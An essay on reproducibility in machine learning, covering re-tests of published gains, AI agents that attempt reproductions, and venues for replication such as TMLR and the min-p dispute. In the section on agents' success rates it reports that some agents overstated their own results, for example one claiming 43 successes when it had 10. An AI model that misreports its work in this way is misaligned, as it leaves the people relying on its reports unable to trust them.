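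Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues first ran SpectralCF's code on the same MovieLens split that its developers had released. Its recall in the top 20 was 50% higher than that of the best simple method. Anyone checking only whether the code worked would have stopped there and reported a successful reproduction.

SpectralCF's developers had not released their data splits for the other two datasets, so Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data randomly. On these random splits, every simple method beat SpectralCF, even the list of the most popular items.

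This contradiction led the researchers to examine the MovieLens data. In a random split, a film that is popular in the training set should also be popular in the test set. In the released data, many films were far more popular in one set than in the other. They measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 if every film has the same number of ratings and close to 1 if a few films have nearly all of them. A random split gives about 0.79 for both sets, but the released test set had 0.92.

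They then divided the MovieLens ratings at random themselves, found the best settings for SpectralCF on the new division, and repeated the measurement five times:

| Method | Recall in top 20 |
|---|---|
| SpectralCF | 18.4% |
| Most popular films | 18.5% |
| Four simple personalized methods | 28.2% to 29.1% |

In the re-test, a 50% lead over the best simple method became a 37% deficit. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues asked the developers about the released data but got no explanation. The problem may have been an honest mistake. The paper described a proper random split of the data, so even a reviewer who paid stricter attention to rigor could have found the problem only by running the code.

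#### Baselines that nobody tuned

Most of the other false gains arose because the original authors had tuned the older methods poorly. They seldom explained how they had done this tuning. NeuMF's developers, for example, adjusted only one setting of the nearest-neighbor method. The code for NeuMF and MCRec also showed that their developers had used the test data to decide how long to train their models.

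Later researchers adopted NeuMF as a state-of-the-art baseline, so a new neural method could look good by beating NeuMF, even though NeuMF was no better than a simple method. Apart from SpectralCF, weak baselines explain most of the false gains here. The original code reproduced the reported results, but the advantage disappeared when the baselines were tuned fairly.

The re-test wasn't entirely fair either. Each neural method had to beat the best of several simple ones, so the simple methods benefited from some of the same kind of luck as the best of the 20 groups. This could explain a narrow defeat like NeuMF's on Pinterest images. It is less likely to explain CMN's defeat on scientific articles, where all four personalized simple methods beat it on three of the four measures.

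In a follow-up covering more papers, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues were able to reproduce 12 neural methods and found that simple methods could outperform 11 of them. None of the 12 was consistently better than older methods that also learn from data.

### Similar findings in other fields

Metric learning trains a network to place similar pictures close together, which is useful for searching images or recognizing faces. Over four years, researchers had reported great advances, often more than doubling the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) concluded that the real improvements were "marginal at best".

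"A Metric Learning Reality Check" found that papers had changed other things along with the method. Most researchers start from a network already trained on ImageNet, and the choice of network greatly affects the results. Before any metric learning, one common network found a matching bird picture 41.1% of the time and another 48.7%. A widely cited 2017 paper used the more accurate network and reported huge gains over methods that had used the less accurate one. At least some of those gains probably came from the starting network.

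Musgrave and colleagues also read researchers' released code. Some researchers had cropped their training images in a more sophisticated way than their papers described. One team's paper didn't mention that part of the network was kept fixed during training, which was worth two points according to the team's code. Reported improvements were often only a few points, so a detail like this could account for an entire improvement. Most papers had also used the test data to choose settings or to pick the best point in training.

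Musgrave and colleagues re-tested every method with the same starting network, the same cropping and the same number of pictures at each step. They chose settings by cross-validation, repeatedly training on one part of the training data and checking on another. Most methods then performed about equally well. This common set-up could disadvantage a method that needs many pictures at each step, since it used only 32. But another group, Roth and colleagues, found many of the same flaws at the same time.

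In reinforcement learning, the main problem was that papers often reported averages from only a handful of runs, because training a program to play a set of games takes a lot of computation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined a benchmark of 26 Atari games and found that conclusions based on such averages often differed from those that accounted for uncertainty. They recommended reporting a range instead of a single score.

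Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, who want conferences to have a track for refutations, say that Agarwal's team evaluated more than 16 prominent publications from the previous six years and found that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their authors had claimed. The researchers whose work was in question helped by sharing their individual runs, a more encouraging response than some computing-education researchers feared.

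*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared several elaborate transformers with its own single-layer linear model, which predicted each future value as a weighted sum of past ones. Across nine datasets, such as electricity use and road traffic, the linear model's errors were often 20% to 50% smaller. The finding applied only to the transformers tested, and a transformer called PatchTST soon did better than the linear models.

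### Optimizers and reasoning

In re-tests of newer work on language models, published gains have shrunk more often than they have vanished. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, and for years most developers have used one called AdamW. Researchers proposing alternatives have claimed that these train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned ten optimizers separately, because good settings for one can be bad for another. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

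A speed-up of 1.1 times still cuts training time by 9%, which saves a lot of money if the run costs millions. But the gain shrank as the models grew, and the largest models in the study were far smaller than those that companies sell. A researcher who tests only small models could honestly report a large gain that would not hold for large ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that the developers of a new optimizer had compared it with a badly tuned baseline. The researcher said publicly that the field would not value a publication about this, and never wrote it up outside Twitter. This is direct evidence, though from only one person, of someone not publishing a correction because other researchers would not reward it.

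In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested methods that were supposed to make language models better at mathematics. Scores changed with the random seed, the wording of the prompt and the hardware. Most reinforcement learning methods brought only modest gains, far below the original claims, while the gains from training on worked solutions held up better.

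AIME 2024, a popular test in this area, has only 30 questions, so one more right answer raises a score by 3.3 points. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each question, the standard deviation of its score across runs would be 9 points. Real models vary less because they always solve some questions and never solve others, but a gain of a few points from a single run is still very weak evidence of improvement.

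### Agents that check papers

Until recently, each re-test took a team of people months of work, so nobody could check a whole conference. AI agents have begun to change that. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used agents to audit the code behind NeurIPS 2025 papers and trace the evidence for the papers' contributions. Their study won the Best Paper Award of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (*MLRC 2026*, 2026).

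Reading code can reveal some of the problems found in the older re-tests. That is how Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that NeuMF's developers had used test data to decide how long to train, and how Musgrave and colleagues found the undisclosed cropping. An agent could check thousands of papers for such flaws, but someone would still have to rerun the experiments to measure how much of the gain depends on them.

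#### How often agents succeed

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested how well AI agents can reproduce published results. They chose 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers and picked the cheapest experiment that supported each paper's main claim. For one paper on adapting image models, the agent had to reach 79.42% accuracy on satellite images, within a set tolerance. Agents received the paper and whatever its authors had released, and had to install the software, fix errors and manage the computing time themselves.

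Another language model then graded each attempt by tracing every number in the agent's report back to the run that produced it. An agent that just copied the number from the paper got zero.

| What the original authors released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

These rates come from a sample with about equal numbers of papers in each group, but at NeurIPS as a whole, a larger share of papers come with code. If its rates are reweighted to match, the strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, would reproduce about 30% of testable papers. It would probably do worse on papers that are expensive to reproduce, which the benchmark left out.

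Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the best agents of late 2026 would probably do better than the ones they tested. Recent models already solve nearly all of CORE-Bench, an easier test in which they rerun code known to work.

Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their allotted computing time, so most did not fail for lack of it. The agents' most common mistake was writing the method from scratch without checking any part of it against numbers in the paper.

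People also find reproduction hard. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Raff reported succeeding in 162 of 255 attempts (64%) without using the original authors' code. Raff chose the papers, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the agents' 15%. Reproduction can fail even when the code is available. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites work by Arvan and colleagues, who had code and data for eight language-processing papers but could reproduce only a quarter of them.

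#### What a failure means

An agent's failure to reproduce a paper is only weak evidence that the paper can't be reproduced. Suppose 90% of papers with full code and data can be reproduced, and an agent reproduces 45% of those and none of the others. It will succeed on about 41% of all the papers, as the best agent did. After a failure, the chance that the paper can be reproduced falls only from 90% to 83%.

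Salunkhe and colleagues make a similar point about 76 attempts in which the agent ran the right experiment but got a number outside the tolerance. People would have to repeat the same experiments to find out whether the agent made a mistake, the paper is wrong, or the seed or hardware made the difference.

The agents' assessments of their own work are not very reliable. They reported 128 successes, but the grader confirmed only 73 reproductions. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes when it had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported only 19 when it had 27.

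Reproducing a reported result doesn't prove that the gain is real. An agent that ran SpectralCF on the released film data would have got the reported number and received full marks, even though the gain was false.

#### Thousands of checks in 19 days

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, organized a much larger effort in the summer of 2026. As Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from ICML 2026, about a third of those accepted. They confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266 of them, or 12%. In 23%, they falsified or contested at least one claim.

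The confirmed problems included a faulty theorem, a program that didn't implement the formula in its paper, and scores distorted by meaningless filler in the input. Some authors have begun to make corrections. But different teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, and some supposed falsifications were themselves wrong. Many other attempts were inconclusive because something was missing or the team had run only a small version of the experiment.

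The 23% is not an estimate of how many ICML papers contain errors. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, participants could browse for papers that interested them, and the company offered $500 for the best falsification or negative result. Both could have drawn people toward papers that looked doubtful.

### What replication costs now

In *RECLAIM*, a reproduction attempt cost an average of $12.21 for computing and use of the agent, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66. At $12.21 per attempt, trying once to reproduce each of the 5,290 papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would cost about $65,000. The true cost would be higher because the benchmark excluded expensive experiments and the estimate doesn't include grading.

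The first attempt therefore now takes little effort, and most of the remaining work is finding out what went wrong when it fails. Three people graded all the runs in *RECLAIM* to check the language model. Hugging Face's organizers re-examined every claimed falsification themselves.

Better records could reduce the work of re-testing. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system that logs everything it does. Its developers deliberately inflated some of the system's claims and asked an auditing agent to find them. The agent scored 0.965 on a scale where 1 means it caught every false claim and raised no false alarms. Ordinary papers don't come with such a complete log, so an agent would find it harder to catch exaggerations in them.

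*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) used AI agents to check the code of conference papers, whose authors filled in checklists and replied to the findings. When authors stated how long their programs took to run, agents could plan which parts to check in the time available. Some agents skipped the longest computations but still asked authors for a missing analysis script.

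If anyone can rerun a paper for $12, reviewers may reasonably want more than a rerun before they accept a replication paper. Work like the SpectralCF re-test would still be valuable, because the researchers had to notice a contradiction and think of a reason for it.

### Where the re-tests appeared

If reviewers always rejected work without a new method, few of these studies would have appeared at well-known venues.

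| Re-test | Published at | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, recommender systems | RecSys 2019 | Best long paper |
| Musgrave and colleagues, metric learning | European Conference on Computer Vision 2020 | |
| Agarwal and colleagues, reinforcement learning | NeurIPS 2021 | Outstanding paper |
| Zeng and colleagues, forecasting | AAAI 2023 | |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues, reasoning | Conference on Language Modeling 2025 | |
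| Iversen and colleagues, audit of NeurIPS 2025 | TMLR, 2026 | Best paper of the reproducibility challenge |

In 2018, ICLR accepted a re-test by Melis and colleagues, which showed that a well-tuned older design beat newer language models. RecSys later gave its prize to a study that criticized a paper RecSys had published the year before. The reproducibility challenge honored a critique of min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word.

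This record counts against a blanket bias against re-tests, but it comes from successful papers, so it has the same weakness as a list of famous rejections. Nobody knows how many equally good re-tests conferences turned down. These studies were also unusually ambitious. Most covered a whole field and contradicted what many of its researchers believed, so they would have met even NeurIPS's current demand that negative results be surprising. Someone who finds that the gain in one little-known paper is half as large as claimed has much less to offer a reviewer.

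Several of the studies also contributed something that a reviewer could have counted as novel. Agarwal's team proposed better statistics, Musgrave's team proposed a better way to measure accuracy, and Zeng's team proposed a new but very simple model.

A prize doesn't guarantee that a gain is real either. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an ICML 2022 Outstanding Paper on training models with condensed data to protect privacy. Carlini and colleagues replied that its method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline and that a standard method was better. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers. The Doc2Vec paper has almost 14,000 citations, but one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced. Like the later use of NeuMF as a baseline, this suggests that researchers sometimes keep using a method after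 its evidence turns out to be bad.

### Did the review criteria cause the false gains?

The re-tests don't settle whether reviewers' demands for novelty and state-of-the-art results led to the weak experiments, since such experiments can also get past reviewers who care only about rigor. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues blame a "hunt for the 'best' model", in which it is often enough to beat a few existing methods on one or two datasets. They know the field well and their explanation is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

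In 2009, before deep learning was widely used in document search, Armstrong and colleagues concluded that years of reported improvements in the field "don't add up". Neural networks therefore can't be the whole cause of the problem, though reviewers may well have wanted better scores then too.

The re-tests of recommender systems covered only accepted papers, so they can't show whether reviewers select for false gains or merely fail to catch the ones authors produce. Re-testing rejected papers would help, because false gains would be more common among accepted papers if reviewers were selecting for them, and equally common in both groups if reviewers were only missing them. One would expect selection if a high benchmark score improves a paper's chances and some high scores are luck. ICLR's archive would be a good place to look because it includes rejected papers, and agents have made the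 first attempts affordable.

Even a clear difference between accepted and rejected papers would not show how reviewers' demands affect authors. Researchers who expect reviewers to want state-of-the-art results may tune their own method harder from the start, in which case rejected papers would contain false gains for the same reason as accepted ones. Detecting this would require comparing venues with different criteria.

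The re-tests also can't show how common false gains are in machine learning as a whole, because researchers usually re-test work they already doubt. For example, before Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues began, others had found that simple methods could match neural ones in document search and in a related kind of recommendation. The failure rate of 11 in 12 recommender methods therefore can't be assumed to hold across machine learning.

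Selective publication probably adds to the exaggeration. Suppose researchers re-test ten fields and the gains disappear in three. If they publish all three failures but only two of the seven confirmations, readers will see failures in three fields out of five. Critics blame false gains on a preference for surprising results, and that preference may also make false gains look more common than they are.

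## Venues and tracks that accept replications and critiques

Researchers so far seem to submit little replication work, even to venues that have dropped the demand for novelty and where reviewers can't reject it for being unoriginal. The journal TMLR gave its reproducibility certificate to about one in forty of the papers it published in 2024, and the first official reproducibility track at NeurIPS, in 2026, has 16 papers.

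### TMLR's two questions

According to TMLR (2026), the journal began taking submissions in March 2022. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, it should accept a paper if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Does accurate and convincing evidence support the paper's claims?
2. Would some of the journal's readers be interested in the findings, and does the paper communicate them clearly?

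The question about evidence matters more. If the evidence falls short, the authors can run more experiments or claim less. The lab that retuned last year's animal-naming network could stop claiming that its network is the best and claim only that it reaches 92% without the new layer.

Reviewers could use TMLR's question about whether anyone would be interested in a paper to demand novelty, so the journal limits how they may use it. A reviewer who isn't sure should assume that someone would be interested. Nobody may reject a paper because its method isn't "novel enough" or because it doesn't achieve state-of-the-art results.

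TMLR reviewers can still reject a replication if it has no wider lesson for other researchers. TMLR's example is a class report that reruns a published paper's experiments, which may teach only the students who wrote it. A study that systematically checks how well a method holds up in other conditions could pass. To earn the Reproducibility Certification, a paper must also add significant value "beyond simple verification", for instance through extra baselines or ablations, according to TMLR's *Accepted papers*. TMLR does not require a new method, but a replication that only confirms earlier results is harder to publish there than one that produces new findings.

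TMLR accepts a much larger share of papers than the big conferences do. The *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) gives the journal's figures.

| | Share of all submissions accepted | Share accepted, without withdrawn and desk-rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| TMLR, 2024 | 51% | 69% |
| ICLR, 2026 | 27.4% | 38.9% |

This doesn't show that TMLR accepts replications more readily, because the report gives no separate acceptance rate for them. Authors also know the criteria in advance and presumably submit papers that fit them.

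TMLR published about 908 papers in 2024 and gave 22 of them, or 2.4%, Reproducibility Certifications. In 2023 it gave 8 for 550 papers, or 1.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. Garcia and colleagues found nearly the same share of replications, 2.5%, in computing education, where many researchers complain that reviewers expect novelty. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Garcia's team counted every replication and TMLR certifies only papers that add something. But dropping the novelty requirement has not produced a large number of replications. The journal's list for August 2026 still includes plenty of new methods, such as FreeFuse, FuseLIP and EquiReg.

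TMLR sorts papers after accepting them, which addresses the old worry about clutter. Editors give the best papers a Featured or Outstanding certificate, and conferences invite some authors to present. NeurIPS invited 88 journal papers to its 2026 meeting, and 64 of them came from TMLR.

### From a class exercise to a NeurIPS track

The computer scientist Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at ICLR 2018. Participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported their results. Teachers found the challenge useful, and the University of Amsterdam built its FACT AI course around it.

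The organizers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge came to think that "reproducible or not" was too crude a judgment, because the best reports tested a paper's specific claims in new settings. They also recognized that the field's usual standard of novelty gave people little reason to reproduce papers, so they looked for better ways to reward the work. Early reports appeared in ReScience, a journal for reproductions in computational science. Participants could present posters at NeurIPS from 2022, and the challenge moved publication to TMLR in 2023. It held its first conference of its own at Princeton in 2025 and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026.

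Authors must first get their paper accepted by TMLR, and a committee then makes a light check that it suits the track. The organizers value a careful failure to reproduce as highly as a confirmation. They don't require results to be surprising, whereas the main track does for negative results. Each paper comes with one guaranteed registration, as in the other core tracks, but it is published only in TMLR and not in the NeurIPS proceedings. NeurIPS (2026) described the arrangement as an experiment.

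MLRC (2026) lists the reproducibility track's 16 accepted papers, which will be presented in Sydney on 10 December. The main tracks of NeurIPS and ICLR now each accept more than 5,000 papers a year, over 300 times as many. That ratio overstates how rare re-tests are, because the other NeurIPS tracks can accept them too and some researchers with suitable TMLR papers may not have applied.

The list gives no affiliations, so it is unclear how many of the 16 are student replications. Eight look like coursework. Each has four or five authors and re-tests one recent paper, and all eight concern fairness, privacy or interpretability, the subjects of the Amsterdam course. This count is a guess from titles and author lists and could be too high or too low.

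Coursework suits replication because students get credit whatever the result. It also allows some useful overlap of the kind Boulesteix and Eugster wanted. Two teams re-tested the same paper on interpreting a type of neural network, and one of the two resulting papers won an Outstanding Paper Award. Two other teams re-tested a fairness method called FACTER.

Established researchers also do this work. In May 2026, TMLR (2026) announced a Reproducibility Certification for a paper co-authored by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, on planning with learned models of the physical world.

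### A track for refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues want the big conferences to set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track. They argue that conferences have no good way to correct published mistakes. A journal's editors can retract a paper or attach a correction, but a conference has no permanent editors and can't compel authors to withdraw. ICLR allows public comments on papers, but few readers see the comments.

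They avoided the word "reproducibility" because a result can reproduce perfectly and still support the wrong conclusion. Several well-known papers concluded that generative models will get rapidly worse as they learn from the output of earlier models. The experiments were sound, but each new model learned only from text or images generated by the previous one. When other researchers mixed that output with real data, which is closer to what companies do, the models got little or no worse.

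In the proposed track, reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous and constructive and whether its subject matters. The criticized authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues compare this to the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, which the conference created because too few people were submitting such work.

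One reason given for the new track is a finding about a badly tuned optimizer baseline. A researcher named Jordan posted it on Twitter instead of writing a paper, expecting that the field wouldn't value one. The new track might not have helped. Its reviewers would judge a critique partly by how influential its target is and how much it changes people's beliefs, so a correction to a little-used optimizer could be rejected there too. Writing a paper would also take weeks, compared with minutes for a post. For a finding this small, a short correction attached to the original paper might be more useful than a separate paper.

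Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues answer several objections, including that the track is unnecessary because main tracks already accept good critiques and sometimes give them prizes, as they did for Agarwal's team. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers have a harder time because many reviewers don't care about the work being criticized, and a few are connected to it. In their example, Kirsch chose TMLR because it invites reproducibility studies but still had to argue forcefully with indifferent reviewers, which suggests that better criteria may not solve the problem.

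Others fear petty or hostile papers, or campaigns against well-known researchers. A critique can also be wrong. One team announced that a defense against manipulated images did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. The proposed answer is strict reviewing and a right of reply, which would catch some of these mistakes but also make critiques slower and more work to publish.

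The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a separate track could make critiques harder to publish in the main one. Hiring committees may regard the separate track as second-rate, and main-track reviewers could send every critique there without reading it closely. NeurIPS could reduce this risk by telling reviewers not to reject a paper because it fits another track.

### The min-p dispute

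Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues offered a critique of min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word, as a sample for their track. The case is unusually well documented, though mostly from the critics' side.

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and a program called a sampler picks one. Raising a setting called the temperature makes the probabilities more even, so the text becomes more varied but less coherent. Samplers therefore discard unlikely tokens. A common one, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed min-p, which keeps a token only if its probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's.

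Their example is a sentence saying that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something:

| Setting | Chance of "light" | Chance of "sunlight" | Chance of "water" | Chance of "sunshine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no words discarded | 98.3% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Temperature 3, no words discarded | 34.4% | 8.1% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Temperature 3 with top-p | 38.2% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
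| Temperature 3 with min-p | 80.9% | 19.1% | 0 | 0 |

If the fraction is 0.1, the cutoff at temperature 3 is 0.1 × 34.4%, or 3.44%. "Water" falls just below that, so min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight". Top-p has to reach 90%, so it also keeps many words that make no sense.

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improved the quality and diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. The paper had the 18th highest score of all submissions to ICLR 2025, which selected it for a talk.

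A doctoral student at Stanford then spent three months trying to improve on min-p, and concluded that he could make almost any sampler look best by choosing which results to present. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) examined each piece of evidence in the min-p paper.

#### Human ratings

In the original study, people rated stories for quality and diversity. The paper compared min-p only with top-p, but a third of the scores in the released data were for basic sampling, which discards no tokens.

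Nguyen and colleagues had pooled the scores from every setting into a single test, which favored min-p. But in some of those settings top-p kept only the top 10% of the probability, which lowered its scores. Schaeffer and colleagues excluded those settings, as the original authors had advised, and made 12 separate comparisons between min-p and the other samplers. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of them at the usual threshold of 0.05. Because a few of the 12 tests may succeed by luck, Schaeffer and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and min-p was then significantly better in only 1.

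The same table also partly supports Nguyen and colleagues, because min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, since the same 53 people did all the rating, but a small real advantage could easily fail such a strict test. These data are better evidence that min-p's advantage was unproven than that it didn't exist.

#### Equal tuning

The critics also re-tested min-p on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They ran four samplers on 18 models at 31 temperatures, with up to six settings per sampler and three seeds. To compare the samplers fairly, they drew the same number of settings at random for each one and recorded its best score, then repeated this 150 times and averaged the best scores. In an accompanying blog post, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 models and that top-p did better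 for the other three.

The original authors objected that the critics had used a question format meant for only one family of models. The critics had copied the format from the authors' notebook, but they reran everything with the standard one. The results were nearly the same, except that min-p now did better on two models. The two rounds of experiments took about 6,000 hours on a fast graphics processor. They covered only one of the paper's benchmarks, so min-p could still have an advantage on the others.

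In a third test, where a language model judged the writing, Nguyen and colleagues tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p. They reported the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.0% rather than 50.1%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.1% rather than 50.4%). The baseline was unfair in the same way as in the example of the 20 groups. Reviewers had rated the paper among the year's best.

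#### How popular was it?

The submission stated that over 54,000 GitHub projects used min-p and that they had a combined 1.1 million stars, GitHub's version of likes. The count came from a search for "min-p", which also finds many unrelated projects. The leading language-model projects had only about 453,000 stars combined.

Three of the four reviewers and the area chair praised the method's adoption, and the area chair also praised its simplicity. This case counts against the idea that reviewers always punish simple methods, and suggests that popularity can impress them, as novelty and scores do.

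#### What the original authors did

Nguyen and colleagues met the critics twice. They added the missing ratings, withdrew the GitHub figures and posted a public comment about some of the changes. They also ran a new human study with different raters, settings and texts. According to the critics, min-p led only in conditions where every sampler could have scored better at a lower temperature.

The final paper keeps its main claims, including that people showed a "clear preference" for min-p. It replaces the GitHub count with the popularity of large software packages that include min-p as an option. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to an author taking credit for a whole library because it holds one of their books. They accept that min-p may sometimes help at high temperatures and that new evidence could change their conclusions.

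#### Rejection, then an award

In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) reports that conferences rejected the critique at least twice. Some reviewers disliked that it criticized only one paper, so the critics added a second case and general standards for evaluating samplers. At ICML 2026, a reviewer called those standards "largely well known" and gave the paper 1 out of 4 for originality. Separately, the paper was referred for an ethics review over possible "insinuations of misconduct".

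Several reviewers recommended submitting the critique to the Reproducibility Challenge or a workshop instead, as one would expect if separate venues give main-track reviewers an excuse to reject such work. TMLR later accepted the critique and the challenge gave it an Outstanding Paper Award, so it will appear at NeurIPS after all, in the reproducibility track.

Schaeffer chose which reviews to quote and was angry about the outcome, so the reviewers may have had better reasons than the post suggests. Schaeffer calls the GitHub figures "fabricated", though a careless search would explain them, and a reviewer could fairly object to that tone in a paper. But the originality mark is hard to reconcile with ICML's instructions, which count new insights into existing methods as original. The reviewer seems to have based the mark on the general standards, which the critics had added to please earlier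 reviewers, and given the critics little credit for finding that a celebrated result was weak.

Meanwhile, other researchers built on min-p. A paper that won a prize at NeurIPS 2025 showed that language models give strikingly similar answers to the same question. The researchers tried min-p as a remedy, saw little improvement and concluded that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer replies that min-p was never shown to increase diversity, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether a better sampler would help. At ICLR 2026, another sampler was selected for a talk partly because it beat min-p. When its developers tried more settings for one model, top-p scored 0.264 on their main measure, against 0.267 for the new sampler.

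These papers count against the argument that users will soon find out which methods work. The Stanford student took three months to find out, and others were still comparing methods against min-p a year later.

### Do critiques get cited?

Researchers who want credit for a critique need other people to cite it, but there is very little evidence on whether people do. In one comparison, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues report that a critique in the online journal Distill has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticizes, a famous one about why small changes to a picture can fool a neural network.

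A critique of a famous paper can do well with 2% as many citations as the original. If the original had 2,000 citations, the critique would have 40, whereas Huang found medians of 5 and 9 citations for rejected ICLR papers that later appeared elsewhere. It would be better to compare critiques with other papers of the same length, year and venue, because the critics could have written papers like those instead.

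RoBERTa is a poor guide here, because most replications don't come with a free downloadable model. TMLR's certificates would make a proper study fairly easy, since they identify the reproducibility papers in a journal where all accepted papers are judged on the same two questions. But with only about 30 certificates from 2023 and 2024, the study could detect only a large difference between these papers and the others.

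### Why are there so few?

Replications may be rare because few people want to read them, because authors get too little credit, or because the work takes too much time and money. The critique of min-p offers some support for the last two explanations. It took months of work, and at $2 an hour the computing alone would have cost $12,000, about a thousand times the average cost of an agent's attempt in *RECLAIM*. Schaeffer hesitated to thank the people who had helped, because questioning published work brings "a high cost with almost no personal upside".

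Replication work can also harm the researcher personally. Early in Schaeffer's career, an adviser expelled the researcher from a laboratory after failed attempts to reproduce some prominent work on how brains and neural networks represent space. Schaeffer submitted a refutation to NeurIPS 2022. When it came out, more than a dozen readers who had badly wanted such a paper wrote privately to say that they had also failed to replicate the work but had not published their results.

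Researchers may get little credit for a replication or critique even when a journal accepts it. Cho and colleagues write that some universities may not count a paper unless certain databases list the journal. Scopus, one of the main databases, approved TMLR only in January 2025, almost three years after the journal opened.

The NeurIPS track raises the reward, but we can't yet tell from its 16 papers whether that works. NeurIPS publicized the track in its newsletter at the end of May 2026, and authors needed TMLR's acceptance by 30 September. In 2024, TMLR took a median of 97 days to decide on a short paper. At that pace, someone who started the day the newsletter came out would have had about four weeks to run the experiments and write the paper, so most of the 16 were probably under way before their authors knew of the track.

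If NeurIPS repeats the track in 2027, a large rise in submissions would suggest that lack of credit had been the main obstacle. Cheaper AI agents could also cause such a rise, so it would help to know how many authors used them. If few people read or cite the papers, that would give some support to the reviewers who found replications dull.
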